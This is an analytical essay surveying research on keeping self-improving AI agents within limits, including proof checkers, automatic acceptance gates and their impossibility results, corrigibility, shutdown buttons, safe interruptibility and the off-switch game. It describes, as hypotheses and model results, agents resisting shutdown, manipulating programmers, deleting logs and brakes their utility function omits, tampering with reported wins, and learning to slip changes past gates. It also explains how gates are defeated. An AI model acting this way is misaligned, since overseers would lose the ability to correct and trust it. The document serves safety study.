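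More recent work on tiling also aims to tolerate error. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes, starts from a 2025 proof that assumes the agent knows which choice its future self will make. The notes allow the agent to be slightly wrong about this, and in their calculation the error carries over to the final result without growing. The error disappears only if the agent keeps learning and the limit on the error holds for every self-modification it could choose. This is demanding because each modification can change what the agent later observes.

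### Keeping the checker fixed

A less ambitious option is for the agent to prove only that its successor keeps the brake. The coding agent can show in T that its successor will act only on proofs in T and will build only agents that follow the same rule. It does not need to prove that T is reliable, because the people who chose T have already accepted that. The invariant is then that the proof checker still controls which actions the agent takes, which is a fact about code.

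Weaver's proposal, which has a similar effect, is to reduce the second agent to a theorem-proving assistant that may think but not act. The first agent would then have to trust only particular conclusions, which is much easier than trusting every conclusion the second agent might reach. For a machine that modifies itself, he says, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite, so an argument in pure logic leads to a write perimeter.

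So Löb's theorem is mainly an obstacle to removing the brake that keeps the agent's checker outside its write perimeter. With that brake in place, a bounded agent never has to approve a new checker. It also can't improve its own logic, but that doesn't seem to matter for an agent that fixes bugs.

Some critics think the obstacle would rarely matter even without a fixed checker. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program, and people change their own minds and habits without formal proofs. The best reply is that an agent making a billion changes to itself can keep its total risk below 1% only if the average risk per change is below about one in 100 billion, and it is hard to see how anything short of proof could give that much confidence. The company's agent makes at most 260 changes a year, so a 1% annual limit allows a risk of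 about one in 26,000 per change. That is still strict, but careful testing and review might come much closer to meeting it. The case for proof therefore depends heavily on how often the agent changes itself, which the company controls through its rate cap.

### Proof and specification

Even a correct proof covers only the property and the model of the world that people wrote down. Suppose the company requires a proof that its agent never opens a file in the passwords folder, and a new harness comes with one. A customer's password then appears in an error log that the agent reads every night, and the agent copies it into a public bug report. The proof was correct, but the property was too narrow. "Never reveals a password" would be a better property, but somebody would have to define a password precisely enough for a proof checker.

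The model of the world can also be wrong. A proof may assume that a command changes only the file it names. If that name is a link to a file somewhere else, the agent can change a file outside its folder even though the proof is still valid.

The Gödel machine's axioms show how much its behavior depends on the specification. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. A machine with this axiom would look for any provable way to make those bits 1, whether or not it did the job the designers meant to reward. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. Other people's need for those resources would affect the proof only if the utility function included it.

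The design does protect the utility function itself. The machine cannot switch to one that assigns huge, unfounded rewards, because it must first prove that the switch is better according to its current one. But this also locks in any mistakes in the current function, as Steunebrink objected.

Safeguards that the utility function leaves out are especially vulnerable. Logging every action takes computing time, which the machine counts as a loss of utility. If the log brings no reward under the axioms, deleting it raises utility, and the machine may well be able to prove this. Schmidhuber's looser version of the target theorem also allows rewrites that leave utility unchanged, so the machine could delete even a safeguard that takes no resources to run.

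### Cheaper proofs

In the 2006 version of his paper, Schmidhuber answered the objection that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help. That objection is much weaker now that language models can write substantial proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step. As long as the checker is sound, it matters little how unreliable the model is.

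This eases one of the limits Schmidhuber describes, that a real machine can use an improvement only if it can prove the benefit with the time and memory it has. Löb's theorem still applies, however fast the search is. A checker confirms only that a proof establishes a statement, so people still have to decide whether that statement is the right specification.

Engineers can state, and sometimes prove, that every tool call in a harness passes through the permission layer. But much of an agent's behaviour comes from its language model's weights, and nobody knows how to state "would not misuse a stranger's password" as a formal property of billions of numbers, let alone prove it.

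Making proofs easier to produce helps most with narrow invariants about code. For example, the guardian that approves new code in Krentsel and colleagues' agent could also require a proof that the code never changes an old entry in the record of actions. The engineer could then read a ten-line property once instead of checking 2,000 lines of code for that fault at every change. This would relax human approval without losing safety on that point, provided that the property is right and the agent cannot edit it. If the agent writes the property as well as the proof, the engineer has to judge whether the property is the one the company needed, because a proof checker cannot determine that.

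## Can an automatic check keep approving good changes and blocking bad ones?

When nobody can state a property precisely enough for a proof checker, a self-improving agent has to rely on an automatic acceptance gate, which might run tests, consult another model or apply some other rule. Any such gate can make mistakes. There are partial mathematical answers to how few it could make and how they add up as the agent keeps proposing changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, examines what a gate could decide in principle. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, assumes that the gate sometimes errs and works out how the errors accumulate.

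### A candidate that contains the gate

Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if every change it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. A change is a real improvement if it raises the agent's true score, which depends on everything the agent would do and may be impossible to compute. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but achieving both is hard. The gate must also always reach a verdict.

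Suppose the software company has a gate that is both sound and complete, and that its current agent fixes no bugs. The proof constructs a new version of the agent that contains a copy of the gate. When the new version receives a bug, it does the following.

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current agent with itself.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it does nothing, just like the current agent.
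3. If the verdict is "reject", it fixes the bug.

The gate must either accept or reject this version. If it accepts, it has approved a change that improves nothing, so it is not sound. If it rejects, it has blocked a real improvement, so it is not complete. Therefore, no gate can be both sound and complete.

The gate can't avoid the trap by running the new version to see what it does, because the new version begins by running the gate, which would run the new version again, and so on forever. The proof also needs a program that can refer to its own text, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.

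Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of one that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, and they claim no new techniques. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are better than the current agent and others are not, so Rice's theorem applies to that property. Moser and colleagues add a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and they extend the result to a task that Rice's theorem does not cover.

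### Search, chance and secrecy

That task is search. The gate receives a list of proposals and has to return one improvement if the list contains any. It doesn't have to judge every proposal correctly, and it may even read the code that generates the list. A similar trick defeats search, even though it looks easier. The list contains one new candidate followed by copies of the current agent. The candidate computes which proposal the search will return, then fails if it is the one returned and works otherwise. The search therefore either returns a failure or misses the only improvement.

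Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. If it always stops, it can use only a finite number of coin sequences on each change, so an ordinary program could try them all and choose the more probable verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that a candidate can run inside itself. Whether people would judge the changes any better remains an open question.

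These theorems all concern the worst case. They show that some candidate defeats each gate, but not how likely an agent is to propose that candidate. An agent that edits its harness to fix more bugs has no particular reason to build a copy of the gate into the harness. A more realistic and milder problem is that the agent gradually learns what kinds of changes pass the gate and proposes more of them.

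### Limits that restore the guarantee

The guarantee holds again if the gate limits how long it runs each version, how many proposals it considers and how long it waits for each one. It can then score the current agent, score each candidate in turn and return the first that does better. The self-defeating candidate no longer breaks the guarantee, because it would have to run this whole search inside itself. That takes longer than the time allowed for one candidate, so the candidate times out and scores zero.

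These limits don't have to be tight. Moser and colleagues point out that the result holds for any limits the gate can calculate in advance, including limits that differ from one version to the next. The company could therefore set the limits based on cost, for example by raising the time limit from an hour per candidate to a day or considering 1,000 proposals instead of ten, without losing the guarantee. It would lose the guarantee if it removed the limits altogether.

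But the guarantee covers only the score the gate can measure within the limits. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and stops each one after ten minutes. The first agent solves all 100 but takes 11 minutes on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 100. The next version solves one task quickly and gives up on another, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 99. After 50 such updates, the measured score has risen to 50 and the true score has fallen to 50. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all 50 updates.

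The gate in this example fails without anyone trying to fool it. It doesn't count slow successes, so it can't detect when they disappear. With a limit of 12 minutes, the first agent would score 100 and the last one 50. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a fixed limit for each round and an occasional check with a longer one. Loosening the limit here makes the gate more reliable but slows evaluation. They leave open how fast the decline could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

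### How false acceptances add up

A gate that is only occasionally wrong may be good enough for one change but not for a million. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement over an endless series of proposals. The gate's false acceptance rates (δ) for each proposal must add up to a finite number, and its true positive rates (TPR), the probabilities that it accepts a safe change, must add up to infinity. The second condition counts every safe change as an improvement, regardless of how much the agent gains from it.

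The two conditions conflict because a gate that keeps its total risk finite has to become stricter, and a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe changes that look like unsafe ones. The proof starts from what the gate can see of a change, such as its test scores. Call the distribution of these observations P⁺ for safe changes and P⁻ for unsafe ones, and suppose the gate accepts whenever the observation falls in a region A. Then δ is the probability of A under P⁻, and TPR is its probability under P⁺. Let ℓ be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. This gives

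TPR = ∫_A ℓ dP⁻

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, splits the right-hand side into two factors for any number α greater than 1:

TPR ≤ (∫_A ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) · (∫_A dP⁻)^((α−1)/α)

The integral in the second factor is just δ. The first factor can only grow if its integral covers all possible observations instead of those in A, and it then becomes a constant C that is the same for every gate. Writing β for (α−1)/α, which is less than 1, gives

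TPR ≤ C·δ^β

If δ for the nth proposal falls like 1/n^p, with p greater than 1, then TPR falls at least as fast as 1/n^(pβ). When the safe and unsafe distributions are similar enough for C to stay finite at a large α, pβ is also greater than 1, so the sum of the TPRs is finite and the second condition fails.

In the earlier example, the gate's false acceptance rate starts at 1% and falls with the inverse square of the number of proposals. Suppose this gate sees a single score that follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe changes, with safe changes scoring one standard deviation higher on average. With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.7, and the bounds on TPR over all proposals add up to about 0.45. The gate would therefore accept fewer than one safe change on average, however long the agent ran.

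The argument does not cover risks that fall more slowly but still have a finite total, such as 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate could then meet both conditions, but considers only the faster schedules relevant in practice. The slower schedule seems relevant too, since the gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides its error budget among proposed changes in almost exactly this way.

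### The ceiling for a million proposals

A second result applies to every schedule, because it counts what a gate can accept in a fixed number of proposals. Let N be the number of proposals, B the total risk budget and Δ the separation, which is the distance between the average safe and unsafe change in standard deviations. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the most safe changes that any gate can accept on average is

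N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

The formula assumes bell curves of equal width. It uses the best possible test for telling them apart and divides the budget evenly, which is the best allocation.

With a million proposals and a budget of 1, the gate can accept at most one in a million unsafe changes, so its cut-off must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. At a separation of 1, that cut-off is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe change. The gate would therefore accept at most about 87 safe changes, even if all million proposals were safe.

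A budget of 1 is also lenient, because if all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Cutting the budget to 0.01 reduces that chance to about 1%, but it also lowers the ceiling to about two safe changes. The company's cap of five adopted changes a week does not solve this problem, because N is the number of changes proposed, not the number adopted. If the agent tries 1,000 unsafe changes in a week and the gate wrongly passes 1% of them, ten unsafe changes pass, which is more than enough to fill the five places.

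Real separations may be much smaller than 1. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) measured values between 0.059 and 0.091 in three simulated robots whose control networks changed at random. At 0.09, the ceiling is about 1.6 safe changes accepted per million, compared with one for a gate that accepts one proposal in a million at random.

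Scrivens also tried 18 gates based on trained classifiers, and none met both conditions. One fixed neural network accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, while another, retrained during the test, eventually rejected everything. These results show how hard it was to tell safe and unsafe changes apart. They are weaker support for the theorem, because a gate with any constant error rate automatically breaks the first condition.

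### A ball of safe changes

Scrivens proposes to escape the ceiling with a verifier that accepts only versions close to one already known to be safe. How close they must be depends on two numbers. The margin m is the smallest distance between the safe version's behaviour and something unsafe, such as the closest a robot comes to an obstacle. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the behaviour can shift per unit of change in the network's weights. Any change to the weights smaller than r = m/L shifts the behaviour by less than m, so it stays safe. The weights these changes can produce form a ball of radius r around the safe version's weights.

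In one experiment, a simulated robot stayed at least 0.326 units from every obstacle. Dividing this margin by L, which was set at 44.57, gives a radius of 0.0073, the farthest the weights can move with safety still guaranteed. The verifier only has to measure how far the weights have moved, which took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. The guarantee covers only the scenarios used to measure the margin.

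The ball is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. One of the theorem's assumptions is that unsafe changes can occur wherever safe ones do, and the ball contains no unsafe changes if m and L are correct. This exception depends on the agent staying inside the ball, so however many accepted changes it makes, it can never get further than r from where it started. In one test, 200 accepted steps used up 95% of the radius and improved performance by about 3%.

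In Scrivens's headline comparison, the classifier accepts 87 changes out of a million proposals and the verifier accepts about 500,000. The verifier's figure assumes that it accepts half of all proposals, which happens only if the proposals are small enough to fit the ball. In the robot experiment, they had to be about 30 times smaller than the changes the classifiers judged. At the classifiers' scale, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million. The 500,000 changes are also all within a single tiny region, and many of them could undo one another.

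### The GPT-2 test

For small networks, Scrivens derives L mathematically, but the proven radius shrinks quickly as the network grows, from 0.009 for 84 weights to 0.00003 for 17,408. A formula for language models, applied to a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B (about seven billion weights), gives a ball with room for about two training steps.

The test on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses an estimate of L instead. The changes affected 147,456 weights added to the model. Scrivens estimated L by changing these weights in 100 random directions and included a fivefold safety factor. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it.

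The guarantee depends on the estimate of L, which may be too low because random directions can miss the one in which behaviour changes fastest. All 50 changes sampled from the ball were safe, but if 6% of the changes in it were unsafe, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. Dividing the margin by the estimated L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the added weights. Eight of the changes outside the capped ball were unsafe. If any of them was within 97 of the ball's centre, the estimate of L was too low despite the safety factor.

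The definition of safety is also a thin one. A model could learn to give away passwords and still predict text well.

### How far a chain of balls can go

When an agent nears the edge of its ball, it can start a new ball centred on its current position, but only after a full safety evaluation confirms that the position is safe and measures its margin. Scrivens calls this ball chaining and describes it as unbounded, though each new ball requires another evaluation.

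With ten balls, a simulated robot on a plane moved 3.5 times the first radius from its starting weights and performed about 10% better. A simulated arm moved 17 times the first radius, and its margin grew as it improved, so later balls were mostly larger. With obstacles in the arm's workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run, and the last few balls hardly moved the weights. Small steps are right near a danger, but an agent whose best improvements lie close to the limit will come to a standstill. In one of five runs, the verifier also accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which could not have happened if the radius had been correct.

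Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, covered the longest distance, 234 times the radius of one ball in 200 training steps. Of those steps, 158 stayed inside the ball and were approved, and the other 42 were checked by a safety evaluation of ten hostile prompts. Moving to the edge of a ball 42 times covers at most 42 radii. So if 234 is the distance from the start, the model covered most of it in steps that left the ball, and only the ten prompts checked those steps.

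Scrivens repeated the experiment with a 50-prompt evaluation, which rejected 20 of the 49 versions tested. The final model failed it too. The ball still approved about three-quarters of the steps. Scrivens presents this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety evaluation, but it could equally be a reason for concern. If the approval rate hardly depends on what counts as unsafe, the ball is only measuring distance, and safety has to come from the evaluation at each new centre, which can make mistakes like any other gate.

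The ball also doesn't transfer to an agent that edits its own harness. Deleting the word "never" from an instruction barely changes the text but may greatly change the agent's behaviour.

### What the ceiling takes for granted

For a million proposals and a budget of 1, the ceiling rises from 87 at a separation of 1 to about 40,000 at 3 and about 600,000 at 5. The low separations that Scrivens measured come from random changes to small control networks. A coding agent's edits are not random, and a reviewer who can read them may find the unsafe ones much easier to recognise.

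The gate can also increase the separation between safe and unsafe changes by running more tests. Averaging 25 independent tests makes it five times as large as with one test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, calculate how many tests a gate needs as its permitted error shrinks. If a new version really solves ten percentage points more tasks, their formula implies that a gate with a 1% error limit needs about 2,700 tests to have a 90% chance of accepting it. With an error limit of one in a million, which is 10,000 times as strict, the gate needs about 5,500 tests, roughly twice as many.

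So the ceiling applies to a gate that checks every change in the same limited way, however small its error budget. Scrivens's results fit this reading, since two of three other methods made no false acceptances once they could run the full safety evaluation on each change. But more tests help only if they can reveal the harm. Running 5,500 tests won't show what the agent would do with a stranger's password if none of them gives it access to one.

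Scrivens argues that overlap between safe and unsafe changes is unavoidable when a system alters continuous weights, but accepts that designers can avoid it by restricting what the system may change. A write perimeter can do this. If the agent can't edit the files that control access to passwords, the gate never has to evaluate changes to those files. Widening the perimeter can therefore make the ceiling apply even if the gate doesn't change.

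The main theorem also assumes that safe changes look the same from one step to the next, as do unsafe ones, and the calculation for a million proposals uses a single value for the separation between them. But a self-improving agent changes what it proposes over time. If it learns to produce edits that look good to the gate, the separation shrinks and the true ceiling is lower than the formula suggests. The ceiling could also be higher, for example if a better agent documents its edits more clearly.

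Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the second mainly tests the first. The central inequality is standard and easy to check. Other parts need more care. For example, an appendix states the impossibility for every schedule with a finite total, which contradicts the exception in the main text. Independent replication matters most for the experiments, because their results depend heavily on the choice of radius and safety test.

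### Accepting fewer good changes

The impossibility results rule out a gate that meets every requirement, so designers must choose which to give up. One option is a sound gate that rejects many good changes, such as one that requires a proof of improvement. To prove that a new version is better, the agent may have to prove that the old one never produces the right answer, and for some programs that run forever no such proof exists. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, a limit separate from the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates. But an agent that finds 50 provable improvements a year may not need the others.

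Wu and colleagues also give up certainty. Their gate divides a fixed error budget among all the tests it will run, which limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. The budget for each test shrinks over time, so good changes need more and more evidence to pass. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot access the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget remains. If the company wants to change any of these, Wu and colleagues require a separate argument that the new arrangement is valid.

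A looser standard limits the share of accepted changes that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) controls the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. Its gate can require less evidence as it accepts more changes, because one mistake among 100 acceptances is a smaller share than one among ten. A language model also adjusts, within preset limits, how much evidence each proposal needs based on its likely benefits and risks. In the paper's experiments, about 3% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 46% for a gate that accepted any update with a higher score. The guarantee assumes that reusing the same test tasks does not inflate new versions' scores by more than the gate corrects for.

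With a limit of 5% and 260 adopted changes a year, the company could expect up to 13 bad ones. It can find and roll back a harness that fixes slightly fewer bugs later. But even one harness that sends customers' passwords to an outside server is too many, so the company needs the stricter kind of gate for any change that could do that.

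## Would an agent keep a limit that it is able to remove?

A gate has less to block if the agent never tries to weaken its own limits. Theorists have mostly studied whether an agent would try to do this by imagining an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody has built such an agent, but the results show which limits it would have reason to keep or remove.

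### Goals and obstacles

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, so without special precautions it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off. It will also protect its utility function, because a future version with a different utility function would win fewer games. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), this harmless-looking goal gives the robot a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

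On this argument, whether an agent has a reason to keep a limit depends on whether the limit is part of its utility function. Suppose the software company gives its coding agent a utility function that counts the bugs it fixes, and sets a nightly budget of $500 in a separate file. The budget only stops the agent from fixing more bugs, so the agent has a reason to delete it. If the function itself instead gives zero for any night on which the agent spends more than $500, the agent has a reason to keep the limit and to reject any change to its harness that might lead to overspending. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an extreme case in which an AI's goal is to use as few resources as possible, and this goal limits its growth.

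Putting a limit into the goal has two drawbacks. The agent will defend the limit against the company too, for example when the company wants to raise the budget to $800. And it will defend the limit only as the function defines it, so if the function counts spending from only one account, the agent has a reason to open another.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make a similar objection to penalties for deception. An agent that would gain from misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread.

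### Three ways to value the future

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled agents whose actions can change the program that chooses their later actions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that one such agent, which modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, will never change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops that requirement, lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, and shows that the outcome depends on how the agent calculates the value of the future.

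- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, and it correctly predicts how its changed self will act.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, good play earns 0.5 a step, and careless play earns 0.1. Playing well is worth 5 in total. The hedonistic agent values the replacement at 10, so it makes the change, and afterwards it only has to stop people from reversing it. The realistic agent foresees that after the change it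 would no longer care about chess, play carelessly and earn a total of 1, so it leaves its function alone. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way and might make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out optimal, then in the situations it actually reaches, it only adopts programs that do equally well by its original utility function. They describe these changes as essentially harmless, but they measure harm only by that function. A brake that the function leaves out is therefore as vulnerable as the log that a Gödel machine could delete.

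Everitt and colleagues describe another useful feature that a realistic agent could lose in the same way. Designers often make a learning agent try random actions now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them.

The realistic agent will also resist its designers if they got the function wrong and try to correct it. The theorem doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its inputs, either. It won't redefine winning at chess, but it might alter the chess program to report wins.

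### An agent that accepts shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other agents. A corrigible agent would keep its brakes even if it could remove them. The paper looks for a utility function that produces this behaviour in a very simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should

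1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. have no incentive to prevent this,
3. have no incentive to bring it about,
4. build successors only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can talk them out of it, which cuts the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either effort reduces the value of its normal work to 9. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the programmers alone yields an average of 5 and talking them out of it yields 8.1. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving them alone yields 15 and provoking them yields 18.9. Only a reward close to 10 makes manipulation pointless, and the right figure changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has much more to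 lose from shutdown, so the reward would have to be larger.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the utility of normal work and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The version in the paper gives the agent

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], if somebody does

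Both expectations depend on what the agent did beforehand. In the second case, the average of U_S cancels out, so the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed] whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any utility to change the odds of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the two expectations are fixed, and the agent can increase its utility only by shutting down.

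The same cancellation makes the agent careless about its successors. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and it would take an extra minute to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If they don't stop, U_S falls, but the amount the formula subtracts falls equally. The agent loses nothing on average, so it won't spend the minute. Soares and colleagues prove that it will accept any gain in normal utility, however small, no matter how much this weakens its ability to shut down. If the coding agent worked like this and ran 0.1% faster without its shutdown code, it would delete the code to gain the speed, because it would place no value on the brake.

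A second fault of indifference is that it can give the agent a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

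Soares and colleagues think a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault. The problem with successors seems harder to them, because the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. An agent has to give up some normal work to preserve its brakes, and nobody has said how much it should give up. There has to be some limit, since an agent that put its brakes above everything else might use all its resources to check that it can still shut down.

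*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent learned to escape human control and reach its own off-button, it would press the button and stop. This would suit a self-improving agent, because it would shut itself down once it could remove its limits. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent has an incentive to behave badly so that people turn it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious, but the incentive applies while people still control the button, which is when the agent would have to do its useful work.

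### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid its brakes without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If each trip brings in one box, a trip earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

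Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate of an action by assuming that it will take the best available action next, so the calculation leaves out any interruption that forces it to do something else. In a similar method called Sarsa, the agent uses the action it actually takes next, even if that action was forced. It therefore learns that interruptions reduce its reward, and it avoids the situations where they occur. A small change fixes this by having the agent update with the action it would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that agents using Q-learning or the modified Sarsa eventually behave as if they will never be interrupted again.

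The proofs require the agent to keep exploring indefinitely, so the button cannot work every time at first. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version for an ideal agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. In this version, the button fails with probability 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps (using the natural logarithm). An operator who needs the button to work the first time would have to give up this guarantee.

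The interruption mechanism in their model is part of the agent, but the agent cannot edit it. A self-improving agent might be able to, and then indifference isn't enough. An agent that expects no more interruptions has no reason to keep the code that makes them possible, as with the successors in Soares and colleagues' model.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. A robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person's decision is useful to the robot because it gives it information about what the person wants.

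Suppose the coding agent is considering a change to its harness that is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Making the change without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An engineer with perfect judgment would allow the change only if it were good, so asking that engineer first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore does better by asking, even though it is fairly confident that the change is good.

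But if the engineer is right only 60% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2, and the agent does better by going ahead alone. The engineer must be right at least two-thirds of the time for deferring to be worthwhile. This minimum rises as the agent becomes more confident that the change is good.

| Agent's probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect engineer | Accuracy the engineer needs |
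|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

An agent that learns more about what the company wants will therefore have less and less reason to keep the engineer, unless the engineer improves as well. The engineer may well get worse, because someone who can properly review five changes a week will make more mistakes when there are 500. If the company relaxes its rate cap, it may therefore also weaken the agent's reason to respect human approval.

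Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. When the robot is certain, deferring is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption, allows any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

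An agent is sometimes right to defer less to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it sees the least value in correction just when it most needs it. A self-improving agent could easily become overconfident in this way. Its rising score on bugs might make it more confident about everything, including things the score doesn't measure, such as how the company feels about customers' passwords.

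Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes worse choices, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions available to the agent. Their model also assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information. If there are other sources, the agent might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

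### A built-in brake on growth

Some researchers think the right architecture would make an agent limit its own growth. Like Steunebrink, they hope a system could control itself, but they rely on the agent's mathematics instead of its upbringing. Buteau's *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026), accepted for the AGI-26 conference, makes this case for agents based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Such an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This quantity is made up of risk (how far the agent expects its observations to be from the ones it prefers) and ambiguity (how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world).

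Buteau's agent evaluates a change to itself like any other action. It doesn't have the resources to simulate its successor exactly, so it has to estimate, with an error that grows at least with the square of the change to its perception. For small changes, doubling the change at least quadruples this minimum penalty. The penalty also builds up over a series of changes, because the original agent has to predict every later version from its current state. If the agent takes ten equal steps in the same direction, the minimum penalties are in the ratio 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, and add up to 385 times the first. Changes to the agent's preferences carry a similar penalty through the risk term.

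The argument needs four assumptions. The agent must judge self-modification by the same measure as everything else. It must lack the computing power to simulate its successor exactly. Any change to its model must change its behaviour by at least a proportional amount, and the changes must affect what it observes. The agent also has to be aligned with people's interests at the start, because the brake resists all change, including correction. Buteau accepts that people would have to correct a misaligned agent from outside.

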